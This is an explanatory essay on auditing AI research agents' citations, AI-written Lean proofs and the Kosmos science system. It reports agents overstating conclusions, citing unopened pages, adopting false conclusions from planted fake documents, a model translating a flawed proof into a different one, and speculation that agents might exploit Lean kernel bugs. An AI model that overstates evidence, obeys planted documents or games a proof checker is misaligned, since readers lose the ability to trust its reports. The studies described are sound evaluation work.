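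Those support figures are probably too low. A language model judged each citation and failed it if the page contradicted the facts, didn't contain them or left the matter uncertain. The researchers calibrated the model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but don't report how often they agreed with it. When judging the topic, the model saw only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't make clear whether the same limit applied when the model judged support. If so, a result in the middle of a long trial report would have counted as missing. And when several sentences came before a citation, the program applied the citation to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last.

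Onweller and colleagues work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that may gain if businesses worry about AI research. But their study's design doesn't obviously favour one AI company over another, and university and industry researchers have found similar problems. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research products for *DeepTRACE*. About 40 to 80% of the research agents' citations led to a page that supported the statement. The study's automated judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (correlation 0.62).

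*DeepTRACE* also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, which ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's research agent to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures are hard to trust because, for three of the seven systems in the table, the unsupported share and the share of statements that were relevant add up to exactly 100%, though nothing in the definitions requires this.

Results also depend on where an auditor looks for support. Amani and colleagues split each answer into single claims and looked for support first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and then in pages the system had found but not cited. The citation right after the claim supported only 30 to 46% of claims, but as few as around 15 to 20% had no support in any of these places. Two auditors could therefore honestly report different support rates for the same answers,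 such as 40% and 80%. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, in which the cited sources didn't support one claim in nine. That rate is much lower than most figures for research agents, but the answers are shorter and the method may have been more lenient.

A claim can be true even if its citation fails. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced citation errors through three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the lead agent. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were claims that the material did support, but with missing or incomplete citations, or with no source recorded for the notes behind them. The sample was only 20 research questions, but it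 suggests that many claims with bad citations may be true even though the teacher can't check them. She should be more suspicious when nothing the system found supports the claim. In Amani and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, an automated judge gave such claims an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported.

Even imperfect citations let a reader find out whether a report is careless. If 40% of the citations in a report fail, and the teacher checks five at random, the chance that she finds at least one failure is

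$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92.$$

If a report has 40 citations and only the one behind its most important claim is bad, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. She would do better to start with the sentences that the conclusion depends on.

### Whether more searching helps

Onweller and colleagues tested whether agents that search longer write better-supported reports. They varied how many tool calls two models could make. The table shows how often the cited page supported the sentence that cited it.

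| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep track of. The open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* partly fit this explanation. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of sentences, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62%.

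Other explanations are possible. An agent that can make only two calls may stick to simple claims that are easy to support. The tables also give percentages without the number of citations behind them, so GPT-5.4's sudden fall between 100 and 150 calls could partly be chance. A study of newer models, described below, found that models that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but among reports by the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference. The study measured something slightly different, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. The teacher has no good reason to trust a report more because it took eighty searches, but the evidence for trusting it less is still weak.

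### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Suppose the creatine report cites four trials, two of which found better memory and two of which found no change. It concludes that creatine improves memory in older people and links that sentence to the two favourable trials. Anyone who clicks the links will find that both pages support the sentence, but the conclusion is too strong for the four trials together.

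*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. The researchers took the main conclusions from each report and had two AI agents search every page the report cited. One agent collected passages that supported each conclusion, and the other collected passages that contradicted or qualified it. A judge model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treated 3 or more as materially misleading.

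On their largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some claims presented a result from one setting as a general rule. Others combined several findings into a conclusion that no source had tested, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Questions that asked which of two approaches was better encouraged such claims, because the agent had to defend a choice.

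The true rates could be considerably lower. A person who scored a sample using the same instructions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two human annotators gave the same score to 58% of the claims and scores within one point to 96%. People can reasonably disagree about how much qualification a conclusion needs, so the large differences between systems are more informative than any single percentage.

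One cause is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. Sharma and Suchdev had seen an agent cite pages it never opened, and Singha Roy and colleagues found the same behavior on a larger scale. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on extracts in the search results, typically about 585 characters long. An extract that short might include a trial's finding of better recall but omit that the trial had 20 participants and lasted a week.

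The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited pages and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. How often this kind of error occurs therefore depends partly on product design, since a company could have its agent read more of what it cites.

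### A bad source with a good citation

A cited page can fully support a sentence and still be wrong. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of the source.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* shows how much one unreliable source can matter. For each of 100 research questions, the researchers made up a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They made the documents look like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and varied the apparent authority of the institution behind them. They inserted documents into the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

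The researchers had invented the false conclusion, so, as expected, no report reached it without a misleading document. With one such document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. Documents that looked like papers misled the agents most often, at 61.0%, and posts least often, at 37.5%. Timing mattered even more. When the document was there from the start, 40.5% of reports reached the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its conclusions, perhaps because the agent had no time left to find contradicting evidence.

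Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply those documents as the user's own files, which an agent may have some reason to trust more than a random web page.

When asked, five models with access to search had each checked every document and classified it as misleading. They included the three models behind the open-source agents, but those three didn't make the same check when working as agents. The researchers tried telling one of the agents to verify its evidence, having a second agent check the finished report, and doing both. This reduced the rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model and the method.

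The experiment ensured that the agents could find a misleading document, so it can't show how often this happens on the real web. But it does show that clicking on links is a limited check. If the creatine report relied on a fake paper of this kind, the teacher would find a real page on the right topic that backed up the sentence.

### Sources the report leaves out

Citations help least with omissions. If a report leaves out a large trial that found no effect, the reader has no link to check. Even reading all 40 cited pages in full doesn't show the reader what else the agent could have cited.

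Researchers can look for omissions by asking about subjects with two well-known sides. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 such questions and called an answer one-sided if it lacked either a statement in favour or a statement against. On this measure, GPT-5's research agent was one-sided 55% of the time and Microsoft's Copilot 95%. One of You.com's two research agents was never one-sided, so the problem can be avoided.

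The test was lenient because a single opposing sentence was enough to pass. It was also harsh, because the questions themselves took sides. One asked "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that explains why not has done what the user asked. On some questions, the evidence also favours one side. More worryingly, GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. If the teacher asks why creatine improves memory, instead of whether it does, she may get accurate citations supporting what she already believed.

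An agent can also end up with one-sided sources by accident, as Xiao and colleagues showed by reordering search results. They also tested this on a public research agent, running it in pairs on 36 debated questions. Both runs in a pair started with the same query and searched the same collection of documents, but the results were ordered differently. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs were making different queries, and 75% had chosen different sequences of documents. In 49% of the runs, the first two documents the agent read supported, on average, a different conclusion from the full collection. Real search results are rarely sorted so neatly, and most agents read more than two documents. Still, both runs in a pair could produce reports in which every citation was accurate.

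An agent's search engine narrows the sources before the agent chooses among them. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received from their search engines, while neither site appeared in Claude's.

The teacher's best way to look for missing trials is probably to find a systematic review, in which researchers have tried to collect every trial on a question and explain which ones they excluded. If the review includes a large trial that the report doesn't mention, she can ask why it is missing. But a new question usually won't have a systematic review yet.

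## What a machine-checked proof does and does not guarantee

Further evidence can't overturn a valid mathematical proof, whereas a large trial that the agent left out could overturn the creatine report's conclusion. A computer can also check every step of a proof, so mathematics is the best case for trusting an opaque process.

### How Lean checks a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a small theorem as an example: $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. In Lean, the theorem and a proof of it could look like this:

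```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line states the theorem, and the other three prove it by factoring the cubic as $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The square is never negative, and $x+1$ isn't negative when $x \ge -1$, so the product isn't either.

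The Lean commands `ring` and `linarith` run programs that work out routine algebra. Nobody has to trust these programs, or the person or AI that wrote the proof, because Lean checks the result. It expands the proof into a much longer version in which every step applies one of a small set of logical rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. If a bug in `ring` produced a false step, the kernel would reject the proof.

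A reader who believes the theorem because Lean accepted it still relies on the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement.

Lean's kernel could have bugs. In the comments under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a reader who had asked better-informed people reported that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them. Another reader replied that a swarm of AI agents might well find a bug and use it. That worry seems reasonable to me, because an agent that tries thousands of variants until Lean accepts one is, in effect, searching for bugs. But programmers have written independent kernels for Lean, and a proof that exploited a bug in one would probably fail in another.

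Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* lists as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The axiom of choice, for example, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. A project that added a false axiom could prove anything, so careful projects print the axioms behind each theorem. A writer can also type `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean accepts everything built on that step, with a warning. The command `native_decide` runs compiled code and takes its answer as proof, so the reader has to trust the compiler too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files contained no `sorry`, no added axioms and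 no `native_decide`.

Definitions are harder to check, because a computer can't determine whether a definition matches its name. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a formal version of the Yang–Mills problem, a question from quantum physics. The formal version's definitions are so loose that a two-dimensional toy model would satisfy the existence statement. Until September 2026, one of its conditions was also contradictory, so no theory could satisfy the definition. Anyone could then have proved any claim about "every such theory", because there were none.

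A theorem's statement can be wrong even if every definition is right. Lean does not flag this error, and the result is what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target".

In 1979 Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four colour theorem. He held that a proof should be convincing, possible to formalise and surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it, and theirs wasn't surveyable. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq. Readers then no longer had to trust a program written for one theorem, only a kernel that many people had used for many theorems, but they still couldn't survey the proof. Nobody will read Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem either, because it runs to 13 million lines of Lean.

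### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what pushes it: friction, pressure and an external force $f$, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

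In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about these equations:

- **A.** In unlimited space with no external force, every smooth starting motion has a solution that stays smooth forever.
- **B.** The same is true in a periodic space, where a fluid that leaves on one side re-enters on the other.
- **C.** In unlimited space, some smooth starting motion and smooth external force have no solution that stays smooth forever with bounded energy.
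- **D.** In a periodic space, some smooth starting motion and smooth external force have no solution that stays smooth forever.

OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 concurrent agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. While solving the problem, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Reading all of that nonstop at 250 words a minute would take a person more than 700 years.

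Nobody has to read the proof to check the theorem. OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the formal results as statements C and D, for every positive viscosity. In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that narrows and spins faster. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

This result depends on the external force. Without it, a fluid at rest would stay at rest. The construction therefore does not show that an unforced fluid can break down, and Statements A and C could both be true.

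The official versions of C and D allow a force, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggested that the force might put the result outside the prize's terms and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, said he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

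Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the Clay Institute meant, and earlier attempts had gone wrong. In March 2025, Kim Morrison pointed out in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) that, in the final line of a public version, a given "problem" had either a smooth solution or a breakdown, but the "problem" already included the starting motion. This comes close to the claim that any particular flow either stays smooth or doesn't, which can be proved without fluid dynamics. In January 2026, somebody used a statement from the same project to claim a solution. Tomas Skrivan objected in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) that a solution there had a time $T$ that was an ordinary real number. If $T$ is how long the solution lasts, the statement covers only a finite time, while the Clay problem is about all time.

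Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof. A specialist can read the two theorems and the definitions they use, which are a tiny part of the files. OpenAI's repository has instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof proves exactly the statement in a separate file, using only permitted axioms. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation uses the same tool. A sceptical reader could instead start from a statement that OpenAI didn't write, such as the version of A to D in Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, and try to derive it in Lean from OpenAI's theorem.

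### The Lean proof and the written proof

OpenAI published the proof in two forms, a paper of more than 120 pages and the Lean files. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean has not checked the paper. They accept that the Lean files establish the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper's proof needs the same peer review as any other.

Their simplest example is the cubic, with a bad proof in ordinary mathematical language. A user told GPT-6 Astra that the cubic has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so that

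$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2 \ge 0,$$

because both factors are non-negative. At $x = 0$, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorisation is false. The reason is also false, since $x - 1$ is negative at that point. The user asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, with code that Lean would accept. The chatbot found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof.

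The machine confirmed a different argument from the written one, but a reader who saw the written argument next to the Lean file could easily think the machine had confirmed that one.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how AI systems usually translate proofs. The system writes a Lean version and revises it until Lean accepts it. The only test is whether the code proves the formal statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

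They found similar departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. For example, OpenAI's paper solves the equation $N\varphi = F$, where $F$ is a known smooth function with average zero on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), and $N\varphi$ is the rate of change of $\varphi$ in the direction $(\sqrt{2}-1,\, 1)$. The paper bounds the solution's derivatives up to order $m$ using the derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+4$. The closest theorem in the Lean files uses derivatives of $F$ up to order $m+5$.

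We can work out whether this matters. $F$ is a sum of waves with different frequencies $k$, where $k$ is a pair of whole numbers.

1. Solving the equation multiplies the size of each wave by at most a constant times $1 + |k|$.
2. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^m$.
3. If the derivatives of $F$ up to order $s$ are bounded, the waves in $F$ shrink at least as fast as $(1+|k|)^{-s}$.

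The solution's derivatives are therefore no larger than a constant times

$$\sum_{k} (1+|k|)^{\,m+1-s}.$$

In two dimensions, this sum is finite if the exponent is below −2. With $s = m+4$, the exponent is −3, so the paper's four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean theorem requires one more derivative than necessary, since it uses $s = m+5$, which gives an exponent of −4. This doesn't affect the final result, because $F$ has derivatives of every order.

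But the calculation above, not Lean, established that four were enough. If it had failed, the Lean files would still have been valid, but the paper would have contained a false lemma. Someone who applied that lemma to a function with only $m+4$ derivatives could have reached a false conclusion.

The two proofs also use different methods in another place. A single solution that breaks down doesn't prove statement C, because a different solution with the same start and force might not break down. The paper therefore shows that two such solutions must agree, and in doing so it bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. At this step the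 paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operator. A formal proof can't simply cite a paper, so an AI system has good reason to use facts it can prove.

When Bastounis and colleagues named each passage and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for differences, it found them in just over three minutes, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

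Their word for these differences, "mistranslations", seems a little unfair, because OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalisations of the *results* in its papers, and a formal proof of a result doesn't have to follow the paper. Still, they are right that readers can rely on Lean if they need only the theorem, but have to check separately any lemma they want to use from the paper.

### Why faithful translation is hard

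Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook with a long list of polynomials. For one of them, the textbook defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which the equation

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r = 1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

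The remark is trivial if $n$ exists, but $n$ may not exist. Suppose the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - n$. Whatever $n$ is, $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ solve the equation, so there is no smallest $n$ without a solution, and $r$ is undefined. Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation that used this function would get $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, so the remark would become $4 = 4$, which Lean would accept.

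So a faithful translator has to know whether $n$ exists. For polynomials with at least nine of the variables $x_1, \dots, x_k$, no program could determine this in every case, even one able to solve the halting problem, which is the unsolvable problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop. More complicated definitions make the task harder, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues informally summarise this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

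The theorem is about a translator that must give an answer for every possible text and never make a mistake. It doesn't imply that any particular paper is hard to translate. A translator that sometimes answered "I can't tell", as a human would also have to, could still be useful. An author who defines the smallest number $n$ with some property usually proves that such a number exists, and the translator only has to translate that proof. It could also add "if such an $n$ exists" to the formal statement, though Bastounis and colleagues might not consider that a faithful translation.

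A project by Meta shows what goes wrong in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved parts of the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

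A textbook is much harder to check than the Navier–Stokes theorem. The reader wants to rely on every definition and result in it, so somebody would have to compare thousands of formal statements with the text. For a single theorem, experts can concentrate on one statement and the definitions behind it.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 fully and special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). It told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent.

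All ten of OpenAI's August results came with Lean proofs. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) reports that this time the company had formalised 300 top-line results from the 719 manuscripts that remained after early withdrawals, or about 42%. Even a manuscript whose top-line result was formalised may contain lemmas that Lean never checked. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

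*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean version could have issues and promised to fix them quickly. The first withdrawals came the day after the release. According to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the same construction. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the false step, which would also have kept the error out of the two dependent manuscripts.

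By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more manuscripts. Together with the three withdrawals, that makes

$$\frac{17}{722} \approx 2.4\%$$

in four days. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so anyone can follow the changes. But 2.4% is not an error rate. It counts only the mistakes that somebody had already found, and few of the manuscripts can have had a careful reader by then.

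A mathematician who wants to use one of the other 400 or so results has to read the proof, formalise it, or rely on the model's record. The record is hard to use because the problems come from many fields, and the early corrections probably depend more on which manuscripts attracted readers than on which were wrong.

Reading the proof can be difficult. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The model's reasoning is no help either. OpenAI published summaries of it for only ten results, and outsiders can't use the model, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes. (Mathematicians had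 asked AI companies to disclose more.)

### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians used to understand a proof before they formalised it, but AI has made it possible to formalise it first. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity, observes that the teams working on Navier–Stokes used Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they had written it up in a way people could follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had a Lean-verified proof by late August. Quanta Magazine reports that he called the first AI-generated proof he received the most horrendous he had ever read. When he and Alpöge released their work early, he apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

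The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, found by a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence on the third day of a run, is a more encouraging example. Like many of OpenAI's results, it has been formalized in Lean, but human experts have also worked through and understood the argument, as Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

The theorem is about polynomials of degree $d$ in any number of variables, where each variable is 1 or −1 and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value has variance $\varepsilon$, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, whose minimum size depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $d$, not on the number of variables. This matters for quantum computing because a quantum algorithm that reads its input $T$ times answers "yes" with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most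 $2T$. An ordinary algorithm can imitate it on most inputs by reading the most influential variable, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until little variation is left. An ordinary computer can therefore answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs without needing exponentially more reads than a quantum computer.

Having experts read the proof mainly helps confirm that the formal statement is right. It adds little certainty that the steps are valid, because the kernel checks steps better than people do. An expert who knows why a problem is hard expects a proof to deal with that difficulty somewhere. If the statement were accidentally too weak, the proof would probably look suspiciously easy. For example, a proof of the faulty Yang–Mills statement would probably look too easy if it used only the toy model.

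Understanding also lets people criticise a proof and build on it. Someone who knows why a theorem is true can see which assumptions the argument needs and try to remove one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do all sorts of new things with them. He adds that this may not persuade people who don't mind leaving such work to AI that humans should stay involved.

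Many users of a theorem don't need to understand its proof. One of Fortnow's readers compares AI proofs to the Risch algorithm, a mechanical procedure for finding certain integrals. The algorithm gives no insight into the answer, but applied mathematicians who only need the integral can still use it. Similarly, an engineer can rely on a verified theorem if she knows what it states.

A mathematician who studies fluids, however, would like to know whether the vortex in OpenAI's proof could form without the external force, which would refute statement A. The Lean files guarantee that the proof works with the force, but they don't show whether the force is essential to the vortex or just made the proof easier to find. To find out, she has to understand how the construction works.

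## How far can AI results in the empirical sciences be checked?

A proof assistant can certify that a theorem follows from axioms, but no program can certify that irradiated cells behave as a report describes, because that depends on the cells. People can still test such a claim by reanalysing the data, comparing the result with what chance would produce, looking for the same pattern in new data, or running an experiment.

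### What Kosmos got right

In November 2025 the company Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an AI system that looks for discoveries in scientific data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how it works. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos works on them for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, in which agents analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end Kosmos writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or a notebook, a file containing the code and its output.

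In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) call these reports "fully auditable", and a reader can find the analysis behind any statement. But each discovery draws on only eight or nine of the roughly 200 agent runs that Kosmos carries out, so someone who followed every link behind one discovery would see less than a twentieth of those runs. A reader who finds an analysis still has to check it, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

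They therefore asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The percentages in the paper fit only one set of counts:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
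| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Hiding Kosmos's code made this a real test because the scientists couldn't just approve its analysis. It also means that some of the 21 failures may have occurred because a scientist chose a different, equally reasonable analysis. The figure for interpretation is the least certain because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77%.

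If errors were independent of one another, the chance that ten statements were all right would be

$$0.794^{10} \approx 0.10,$$

or one in ten. Real errors probably cluster, because Kosmos builds later analyses on earlier ones. In that case flawless passages are more common than this suggests, and so are passages with several mistakes. Clustering doesn't change the average, though. A typical report describes three or four discoveries and makes about 25 claims for each. About five of the claims behind each discovery would therefore be wrong, and nothing in the report marks which five.

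The claims that matter most are usually interpretations. One Kosmos run compared two kinds of neurons in mice of different ages, one of them from the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that the entorhinal neurons' genes for flippases, proteins that keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane, became less active with age. It combined this with a finding from the literature that one of these fats, when exposed on the outside, signals the brain's immune cells to eat the cell, and concluded that this might be why the neurons are vulnerable.

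Mitchener and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same data, and then on mouse data from another research group, which showed a smaller change in the same direction. Human brain tissue from an early stage of Alzheimer's disease showed a similar trend. These are good checks on the claim about gene activity, particularly the ones that used other people's data, but none shows that immune cells eat neurons because of that change. Showing that takes a laboratory experiment, and Rodriques and Hinks wrote that the company was working on one.

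### A comparison with random genes

Two outside researchers soon tested three other Kosmos hypotheses, all about radiation biology, in *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025). For each one, they built a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the claimed connection did not exist. Their null models used random genes. If the genes Kosmos named are good predictors, genes picked at random from the same data should usually do worse.

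**DNA repair and p53.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of five genes that respond to DNA damage would predict how strongly cells reacted to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control that reaction. Only four human cell lines had complete data. The auditors ranked the four by the activity of the five genes and again by the strength of the p53 reaction. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.40, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). They then tried 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% produced a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

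Some arithmetic explains why the share is so high. If $d$ is the difference between a cell line's two ranks, the rank correlation for four cell lines is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum d^2.$$

Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. A random order would therefore produce a correlation at least as strong as that of Kosmos's genes 75% of the time, which is almost exactly what the auditors found.

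The same arithmetic raises a problem for the audit. Two of the 24 orders give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect result would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the auditors required less than 5%. No set of genes was likely to pass their test on four cell lines, however good the hypothesis was. It would be fairer to say that the dataset was too small to tell than to call the hypothesis refuted, as Nusrat and Nusrat do. Either way, Kosmos made a mistake in presenting the connection as an interesting discovery.

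From data on 16 breast cancer cell lines, Kosmos proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation could predict how strongly groups of other genes would respond to it. OGT failed the audit because its correlation with the response was only 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did at least as well. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Radiation biologists would not normally suspect CDO1, so this was the audit's clear success.

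Kosmos proposed a 12-gene signature for prostate cancer, in which the genes' average activity could predict how soon the cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, the signature correctly predicted which of two patients' cancer would return first 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of 5,000 random signatures did as well. But when the auditors measured how much the risk of recurrence rose with average gene activity, 37% of random signatures had an effect at least as large. They classed the result as ambiguous.

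An ordinary significance test would have given this signature a p-value of 0.007, which many readers would take as strong evidence. But random signatures often pass such tests too, because many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, which tend to come back sooner. A 2011 paper by Venet and colleagues, cited by the auditors, found that most random signatures were significantly associated with breast cancer outcomes. Comparing the signature with random ones takes account of this.

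The auditors may have judged the signature too harshly. They measured the rise in risk per unit of the score, and they don't mention putting the scores on a common scale. Without one, a random signature whose score barely varies between patients can have a large effect per unit and still predict little. The signature did well in the comparison of pairs, which doesn't have this problem.

Nusrat and Nusrat could check Kosmos's claims about these genes without seeing its reasoning. They needed the names of the genes, a prediction precise enough to be wrong, and the public datasets. With those they could raise what Pollock would call an undercutting objection, that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Kosmos's explanation of the p53 result might even have hindered them. They suspect that it used familiar biology to give a convincing account of a pattern that was probably noise.

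Still, the strength of this evidence depends on how Kosmos found CDO1. The 0.39% amounts to 39 of the 10,000 random genes. If Kosmos had scanned every gene in the dataset for the best predictor, it would almost certainly have found one this good, whether or not the gene had anything to do with radiation. The correlation is much stronger evidence if Kosmos picked CDO1 mainly from the literature before looking at the data. The auditors think the literature may have guided it, but they can't determine this from their test.

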